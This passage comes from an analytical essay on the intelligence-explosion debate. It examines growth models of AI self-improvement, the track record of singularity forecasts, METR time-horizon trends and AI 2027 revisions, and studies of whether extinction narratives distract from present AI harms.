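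Thorstad then argues that the main philosophical defenses of an intelligence explosion do not overcome these objections. David Chalmers claimed that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, who was not very different from an average person, helped to produce the computer, while the average person produced nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence that the same relation would hold through many rounds of self-improvement.

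Bostrom calculates the speed of progress by dividing the effort put into improving a system by the system's resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. Suppose the system does the work itself, so that effort is proportional to A. If recalcitrance stays constant, φ is 1 and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/A, φ is 2, and on Bostrom's figures intelligence approaches infinity after 18 months.

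Bostrom justified falling recalcitrance by supposing that computers had kept doubling in capacity with roughly constant effort. But according to the economists Thorstad cites, the chip industry needed about eighteen times as much research effort to keep up the pace in 2014 as in 1971, which is evidence of rising recalcitrance.

This is a convincing reply to Bostrom's use of Moore's law, but some of Thorstad's other points are less decisive. The bottleneck in his example would prevent an infinite speedup, but research that ran ten times as fast would still fit a decade of progress into a year. The comparison with chess depends on the scale used to measure skill. A player who gains 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by roughly ten, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in those odds. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, which is a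 problem for both Thorstad and the people he criticizes.

Diminishing returns do not settle the matter either. Chipmakers kept Moore's law going by adding researchers and money as ideas became harder to find. An AI that could do research would let its developers add researchers much faster than universities can train them. Progress would then speed up or slow down depending on whether the supply of researchers or the difficulty of the problems grows faster.

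### Modis and the height of the ceiling

Modis also expects growth to slow, since he thinks Kurzweil has mistaken an S-curve for an exponential. The standard equation for an S-curve subtracts a term from exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K,

where k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. When A is 1% of K, growth is only 1% slower than exponential, which is too little for most measurements to detect. When A is half of K, growth is half as fast, and anyone can see the curve bending. Kurzweil could therefore be looking at the early part of an S-curve and have no way to tell from the data.

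But fitting an S-curve also requires estimating its ceiling, and Modis got the Internet's ceiling wrong. He was right that adoption would level off, since it can't exceed 100%, but use in the United States is already about 20 percentage points above the ceiling he predicted. Estimating a ceiling for AI is much harder because AI has no known natural maximum comparable to 100% adoption.

Kurzweil can also accept that every technology has a ceiling, since in his account the next technology takes over. But the four replacements on his chart of computing hardware don't establish that a fifth will come in time, and neither does the curve for the old technology. Popper's argument applies directly here, because Kurzweil is relying on a technology that nobody has invented.

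### Quiggin on demand for computation

Kurzweil expects cheaper computing to attract more money. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) asks whether buyers will want enough computing. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to a change in price. If the elasticity is 1, people buy twice as much when the price halves, so they spend the same amount. As the price falls, they spend more if the elasticity is above 1 and less if it is below 1.

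Small differences in elasticity matter a great deal when prices keep falling. After ten halvings in price, computation costs about a thousandth of what it did, and total spending on it is four times as high if the elasticity is 1.2 but a quarter as high if it is 0.8. Quiggin observes that the elasticity has been close to 1 for decades, which is why information technology has kept a fairly constant share of the economy despite enormous improvements.

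Quiggin sees two possible outcomes. If superintelligent agents become a reality, AI will grow so fast that it takes over the economy. If AI transforms some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leaves others much as they were, society will gain a lot, but investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centers. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible at present, citing a chart in which spending on AI use has stopped growing, though he says nobody can be sure.

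His 2005 review of Kurzweil, which he reprints with the new essay, gives an example of uneven progress. The book took six weeks to reach him from its American publisher, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship, even though anyone with an Internet connection could by then download shelves of books in minutes.

Quiggin's argument is about money, while an intelligence explosion requires ability, but the two are connected because companies pay for chips and experiments with revenue or with money from investors who expect revenue. If demand is weak, they will have less to spend on the next system. But past elasticities come from a period when computers mostly helped people work. A system that could do a whole job would compete with workers, whose wages are a far larger part of the economy than computing, and demand for it could be much more elastic. So the historical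 figure is a good reason to doubt that computing will come to dominate the economy through ordinary improvements, but it tells us little about what would happen if AI could replace most workers.

### Eth and Davidson on returns to software research

An intelligence explosion might not require more computing hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the amount of hardware stayed the same. More efficient software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, which would then improve the software further.

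The outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient, so the same chips can supply four times as much research, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.5, each round of improvement supplies less new research than the last, and progress fades. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady pace. Eth and Davidson thought it plausible that r is above 1.

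Ord's equations show how this is related to the exponent φ. Let A now be the efficiency of the software, L the amount of research labor, and δ a constant. Then

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here λ is less than 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find, which is Thorstad's second objection. If AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power C, then L = CA, and substituting this gives

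dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

So φ = 1 + λ − β. In the same model r = λ/β, and both φ and r exceed 1 whenever λ > β. For example, if λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2 and φ = 1.1. In this case ideas become harder to find, but growth still accelerates because the supply of research grows fast enough to compensate.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the researchers Ho and Whitfill have estimated r in three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be progressing ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation. The paper is not an independent check on Eth and Davidson's argument, because both are among its authors, as are employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

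In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that claims about such an explosion rest on weak data and misspecified models, and they recommend targeted experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two errors in earlier analyses. Some analyses underestimated how fast software had improved, which made an explosion look less likely than it should. They also ignored that some innovations help much more when developers train very large models, which made an explosion look more likely than it should. If researchers can find such innovations only by running large experiments, a fixed supply of chips will hold them back.

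Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody yet knows whether they do. Training can take three months or more, which limits how short Ord's generation time can be unless developers find ways to keep improving a model after training.

The estimates also measure efficiency, meaning how much work a given amount of computing power can do. A million copies of a system that can't do some essential part of the research would still have to wait for people to do it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency and capability separately. In its model, gains in efficiency alone eventually stall because of such tasks, so AI would also have to become capable of more of them for progress to continue. Ord makes a related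 point when he describes models like Eth and Davidson's as models of a labor explosion, since they leave out any increase in intelligence. He thinks they may therefore understate what could happen, because AI systems doing research could work on making their successors more intelligent as well as more efficient.

Thorstad's reply to Chalmers applies here too. Ho and Whitfill's estimates come from a period when humans did most of the research. They are much better evidence than an anecdote about Turing, but r could fall as the easier improvements run out. An explosion that began with r at 1.5 would slow down once r dropped below 1, and we can't tell from the present value how much progress would come first.

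Predicting a date requires even more precision. In the earlier example, with c = 0.5 and λ still at 0.6, A becomes infinite at about time 7 if r is 1.9 and at time 20 if r is 1.2. If r is 0.9, A never becomes infinite. Better data could narrow that range. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor, since outsiders need those figures to estimate r. Popper's argument doesn't rule out collecting them, because they describe past spending.

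## How dated predictions have fared and what current measurements support

For more than a century, people have predicted dates for a singularity, and several of those dates have passed. The accuracy of the expired predictions is some guide to how much confidence the remaining ones deserve. Forecasters today also have measurements of AI that their predecessors lacked.

### Adams, Vinge and Kurzweil

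According to Fisher and Severini, Henry Adams calculated that the curve of progress would turn vertical by 2025. AI advanced quickly that year, but the rate of progress remained finite. Adams extrapolated from coal, so even if his date was close to that of something important, his method doesn't deserve credit for it.

Vernor Vinge's forecast is harder to grade. In 1993 he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023 without a superhuman machine, though a defender could say that people already had the means and hadn't finished using them. Nobody can check that claim until someone builds the machine. Vinge also gave a looser window of 2005 to 2030 for the machine's arrival. He was right that it wouldn't arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away.

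Ray Kurzweil has given graders much more to check. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them. Of their ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". For a second group of volunteers, the figures were 30% and 57%. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct (94%) on one list and 127 of 147 (86%) on another.

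Kurzweil did worse over twenty years. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 34 volunteers rated 105 statements, with 24% judged true or weakly true, 67% false or weakly false, and the rest undecided. They rated the prediction that there would still be a human underclass as the most accurate. Five predictions were plainly false according to every volunteer who rated them, including the prediction that phone calls would routinely project three-dimensional images into people's eyes.

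Some readers defended Kurzweil's predictions as right but roughly ten years early. Speech recognition and automatic captions, for example, became good enough for everyday use only shortly before 2020. But Kurzweil claims to be good at timing. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he began studying technological change because he noticed that technology businesses often fail by releasing a working product at the wrong time.

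The percentages depend heavily on how the graders divide the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would remain conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave a failed prediction half marks. Many of the statements are also correlated, and neither grading included a rival forecaster for comparison. Armstrong considers Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". The gap between 42% and 94% matters more for judging confident forecasts than the 42% does. Someone who overrates his past accuracy by that much has probably also been too precise about his future dates, 2029 and 2045.

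### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Adams, Vinge and Kurzweil are remembered partly because they were bold, so their record may be unrepresentative. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a larger sample. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong, who also ran the Kurzweil gradings, reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range. This makes the predictions comparable but discards their uncertainty, so a forecaster who said "between 2020 and 2100" counts the same as one who was sure of 2060.

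The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more, so many of them must be badly wrong. Of the 95 predictions, 34 gave a date 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their dates had clustered at a similar distance. Predicting something about twenty years away is convenient for forecasters, because it makes their work sound important and is unlikely to be proved wrong before they retire.

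Another suspicion is that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and Joel Garreau, who wrote the Prevail scenario. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predicted dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected death, about 17% would have been that close. The data therefore give the suspicion little support.

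Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that nobody could tell experts' predictions from other people's. This turned out to rest on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently misread a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, and so counted a prediction as "expert" if it relied on authority rather than on a model or an argument. Kurzweil and I. J. Good appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field:

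| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In small samples, AGI researchers predicted much as futurists did, and were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away. They may have known more, but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to make a career of it. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that this selection makes the median prediction around two decades earlier, and that people who volunteer a public prediction give dates up to a decade earlier than people who answer a survey. In Donald Michie's 1970s survey, most computer scientists seem to have expected human-level AI no earlier than 2014, which was more accurate than the best-known public predictions of the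 time.

These are rough estimates, and adding thirty years to any date the head of an AI company gives would be too simple. Armstrong and Sotala attribute the poor record mainly to a lack of feedback. Experts judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, and in 2012 almost nobody who made predictions about AI got to find out. Forecasters can now check a prediction about a benchmark within months. The old record may therefore understate how well they can predict the next year or two, but it is still a good reason to distrust a precise date in the 2040s.

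### Where skeptics were wrong

Skeptics have fewer failed dates, partly because many never give one. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument holds that a computer following rules understands nothing, however well it behaves, so no machine's behavior could refute it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) nevertheless includes Searle and another skeptic, Hubert Dreyfus, among its five case studies. Armstrong and Sotala recommend looking for a testable claim in such arguments, even if the philosopher would not have put it that way.

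On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a critic of exaggerated claims about AI, published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates running to 2050. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, he began grading them annually (Brooks, 2019). He deserves credit for making his claims testable, although he grades them himself, as Kurzweil did with his own.

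Recent progress has surprised many cautious forecasters. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*. The paper concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. A forecaster who underestimates benchmark progress can still be too optimistic about AGI, if high scores turn out to require less general ability than people supposed.

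One of Walsh's 2016 objections, that learning systems did nothing to improve their own algorithms, is also out of date. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems working on their own have since found better solutions than human experts to a research problem in AI safety. Another automated system thought of research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. These results do not affect Walsh's main prediction, that self-improvement will not run away. He also expected superhuman AI between about 2046 and 2056, which could still prove correct.

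### From sixteen hours to a working year

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, has produced the measurements that forecasters now use most. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours.

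How long would it take to get from there to 2,000 hours, roughly what one person works in a year? The number of doublings required is

log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer a figure of four to four and a half months. Counting from May 2026, these rates give:

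| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | A horizon of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | early 2028 |
| 4 months | 2.3 years | autumn 2028 |
| 196 days | 3.7 years | early 2030 |

The projected dates depend less on the starting point than on the growth rate. If the model's true horizon was already 32 hours, the first date comes only three months earlier. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to 20%, and a change of that size shifts the same date by about a month.

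METR also warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, so all seven doublings lie beyond what it can test. The calculation assumes that the trend will continue, which the data so far cannot confirm.

A 2,000-hour horizon would still not be a singularity. It would mean that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about a year of work. If a project consisted of ten such tasks in a row and nobody checked the work in between, the model would finish all ten about once in a thousand attempts. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, whereas much of a year's real work is finding out what needs doing. Most importantly, a model could do a year's worth of programming without being able to speed up AI research enough to start a feedback process.

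Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They also report strong disagreement about whether the doublings will speed up. Forecasters have to use their judgment on both questions. In April, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon he thought full automation would require, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

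### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit entire files. According to a chart that Willison (2026) describes on his software blog, the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

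These figures show that researchers use AI heavily, but not how much faster the research goes. A person may still decide what code to write and whether it works. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind the 26%. Spending measures what goes into research, not what comes out. Willison guesses that its steep rise from late July began when OpenAI's staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Chan and colleagues say this model still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

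In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists try to work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that AI can keep going without additional human researchers or computing power, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for cases where ability becomes infinite in a finite time.

In their basic model, researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or one doubling about every nine months. The model depends on three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in something else:

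- *a* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on the rate of further improvement, holding AI's contribution to research constant. It is below 1 if ideas become harder to find.
- *b* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on what AI can do.
- *c* is the effect of AI's capabilities on the rate of further improvement.

Acceleration sustains itself if

a + b × c > 1.

Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.5 and c is 0.6. The total is 0.9, and progress gradually fades unless people add more researchers or computers. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and c rises to 1, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates. (These numbers are only for illustration. The total does the same job as the exponent φ in the growth equation.)

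Cunningham and colleagues measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the gain has been around 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. On this estimate, better AI is making AI research more productive, but not by enough to sustain an acceleration, though the effect has been getting stronger.

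The 9% comes from productivity gains that engineers reported themselves, and people may misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues likewise write that the threshold has not been reached but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not a separate estimate.

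The result is compatible with Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, which point to acceleration, because those estimates apply to a future in which AI does all the research. The 9% describes the present, when people still do much of it. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, one company's computers could do the work of at least several million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

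More researchers would still need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Programs can generate their own training data in mathematics and coding, because a computer can quickly check the answers, but checking an answer in biology may require an experiment that takes weeks. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI might keep getting better at making AI research more efficient while improving much more slowly at tasks such as running a hospital. That acceleration would be self-sustaining, but most people outside the industry might not notice a singularity.

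### How AI 2027 has fared

The *AI 2027* team has publicly checked its scenario against events. Late in 2025 Kokotajlo said that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, as eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model the team released that December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

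Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reversed their verdict in November 2026. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* cites a new METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level that the *AI 2027* scenario reaches five months later.

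The forecasts have moved a great deal in the meantime:

| Date of forecast | Whose forecast | What they expected |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo (median) | An intelligence explosion in 2028 |
| December 2025 | The team's model | Full automation of coding in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo (median) | Full automation of coding in mid-2028, instead of late 2029 |
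| August 2026 | Kokotajlo (50% chance) | A superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors of the update | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 |

The December dates come from *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* by the Japanese technology editor 一色, who had found *AI 2027* rather close to fortune-telling. 一色 also admits to dismissing the excitement about ChatGPT and realizing only later that it had been a turning point.

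The rows don't all describe the same event. Kokotajlo and his colleagues count coding as fully automated when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher is a stronger system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even so, in December the team expected slow progress, and it now thinks the stronger system will likely arrive next year.

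Revisions this large show how uncertain each forecast was when it was made, though the forecasters were right to respond to new evidence and had said they would revise in both directions. The November verdict also depends on a rough estimate for one company. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true speed were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. If AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration throughout that range, its contribution could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.4 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They say their modeling may contain errors but doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

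At twice the old rate of progress, a year's advances take six months. Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as several years' advances in months or less, so Anthropic's reported speed is still well short of one. That speed also doesn't show that the acceleration would continue without more people and computers, the condition Cunningham and colleagues set.

### What forecasters now expect

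Current forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century, but the people who make them are predicting different things:

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would choose AI researchers over the best human team working without AI | Probably 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |
| Chan and colleagues | AI can carry out AI research projects that take people months | Mid-2028, on some tentative extrapolations |
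| Clark | AI designs its own successor without human help | By December 2028 |
| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 |
| Wood | AGI | 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (median), if it happens before 2100 |
| Kurzweil | The singularity | 2045 |

The Institute's 2050 date, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before then that AGI exists. Combining the two gives a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so an expert who reports 2050 may still think it more likely than not that AGI will come later or never. The survey also ran in April and May, before the METR estimate that changed Lifland and colleagues' minds.

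A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 without contradicting a median of 2050 for the Institute's much more demanding event, because it might still do worse than a good lawyer or manager at their work. But Lifland and colleagues expect it to set off an intelligence explosion, which would quickly make AI capable of those other occupations too. Anyone who accepts their date and still expects AGI around 2050 must think that the feedback from AI improving AI will fade, or that skill at AI research will carry over poorly to other work.

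## Whether attention to a distant outcome crowds out present concerns

Forecasts of a technological singularity range from 2027 to the middle of the century. Whether they draw people away from present problems depends on what people stop worrying about, discussing or paying for once they take such a forecast seriously, regardless of which forecast is right. Researchers have tested the effect on worry with some care, but know much less about the effects on attention and money.

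### Three experiments with extinction headlines

The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, each of whom took part in only one. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

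Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. A second read five about harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

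Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI could cause an outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating. The last column shows how easily chance could produce such a difference. Researchers usually call a value below 0.05 significant. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because a few of the 69 hypotheses they were testing would look significant by luck.

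| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
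| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not lower ratings of its capability to cause harm now, and in the first study they raised those too. Participants in the third study also rated immediate harms well above existential ones for capability and likelihood, and rated the two about equally for impact.

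The fall of 0.42 points in the second study is the only result that fits the claim that distant risks divert concern from present ones. After reading about extinction, people thought that bias or job losses would matter somewhat less if they occurred, perhaps because a biased hiring program looks minor beside human extinction. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 narrowly misses the usual threshold, so the result should not be dismissed. But the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category, found a slight rise. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which makes a fall of more than 0.2 unlikely. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which is small even if it is real.

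The paper's title therefore claims more than its text, which reports no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said discussing long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### Brief exposure and free answers

A government adviser who has heard about superintelligence every week for three years has had far more exposure to the idea than someone who reads five headlines, and longer exposure seems to move people further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk followed by a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if nobody impeded its development, rose from 50% to 70%. Those who knew least beforehand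 changed their minds most, and 96% afterwards agreed that the risk should be a global priority. However, the audience had chosen to attend, and the results cover only the distant risk, so they don't show whether people became less concerned about anything else.

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study could rate every danger highly, whereas a ministry has to divide its staff among them. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about petitions and other social issues, but they used only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact to test for distraction.

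The experiments also tested warnings, but many predictions of a singularity are promises. A confident prediction that machines will cure most diseases by 2045 gives people a reason to stop worrying about a disease, whereas a warning gives them a reason to worry about AI. The group that read about AI's benefits came closest to receiving such a promise, but the paper tested for distraction only with the headlines about existential risk.

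### Newspapers and conferences

Worrying about a distant risk need not reduce worry about present ones, but newspaper space is limited, so coverage of one can displace coverage of the other. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported some negative effect of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6%) mentioned harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, and 32.9% mentioned legal harms, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks, with a slightly higher share in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

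Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one on a present harm, the press would have diverted about 7% of its coverage. But environmental harms appeared in only 1.9% of the articles, about a quarter as many as existential risk. Paywalls and missing pages kept Allaham and colleagues from accessing most of the articles they had found, and the language model they used to sort the rest was only moderately accurate. Because they pooled nearly three years of coverage, their totals can't show whether reporting on present harms fell after the extinction warnings of 2023.

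*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) likewise finds that journalists stress tangible harms to society more than researchers do. But some coverage is hard to classify. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) finds that articles published after ChatGPT's release contained more warnings, and more of them referred to "AI risks" without saying which. A minister who reads such an article might fund work on bias, superintelligence, or neither.

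Research careers are another scarce resource. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for work on AI safety, which includes existential risk, and AI ethics, which focuses on present harms. They found 2,874 papers on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. In their network of authors, 83% of collaborations were within one field.

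Neither safety nor ethics research was far larger than the other, though the count depends on the choice of conferences. Two of the twelve specialize in ethics, and "safety" includes plenty of work on the reliability of present systems. More importantly, the two fields together produced only about 6% of the 102,329 papers at these conferences, so safety research could have grown a great deal by drawing people from outside both fields. Critics can argue that, because the fields are separate, a student who joins one may be lost to the other. But among authors with at least two papers, 51% had published work that matched the keywords of both fields.

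### Laws and grants

There is less evidence about governments. Swoboda and colleagues, who judged the charge of diversion largely unsupported, point out that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses, even though warnings of extinction were prominent at the time. Britain's AI Safety Summit that year did emphasize existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues consider this normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits give priority to global warming over air pollution or habitat loss. They also cite a 2023 analysis that found that Google searches on AI ethics had held steady or risen and that donors were still funding organizations in the field.

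Steady searches and grants suggest that interest in present harms did not collapse. They are weaker evidence that distant outcomes did not divert attention from those harms, because ChatGPT was increasing interest in everything about AI at the same time. An ethics organization whose income held steady during the boom might have grown much faster if donors had not also been drawn to distant outcomes. Donors also often decide on grants months before they pay them, so the grants paid in 2023 may partly reflect earlier priorities.

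*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* mentions a contrary argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential agendas for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. This could happen even if people remain just as worried about those harms. For example, inspectors may never record a harm if their official form has no box for it.

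### Extinction warnings and public action

Some people who fear extinction from AI complain that hardly anyone acts on the warnings about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that three years of prominent warnings have not produced sustained mobilization. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the Center for AI Safety's statement, the open letter calling for a pause and the British summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

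On one view, *AI 2027* could get a burst of press coverage and still seem unreal to most readers, because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

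This method compares messages with each other, so one of the six themes has to come last even if all are persuasive. It also measures what people find compelling, which may differ from what they do. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, and seldom saw a political issue. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilize the public and are recommending a strategy for doing so, though their finding is awkward for a movement whose members say they were moved by warnings of mortal danger.

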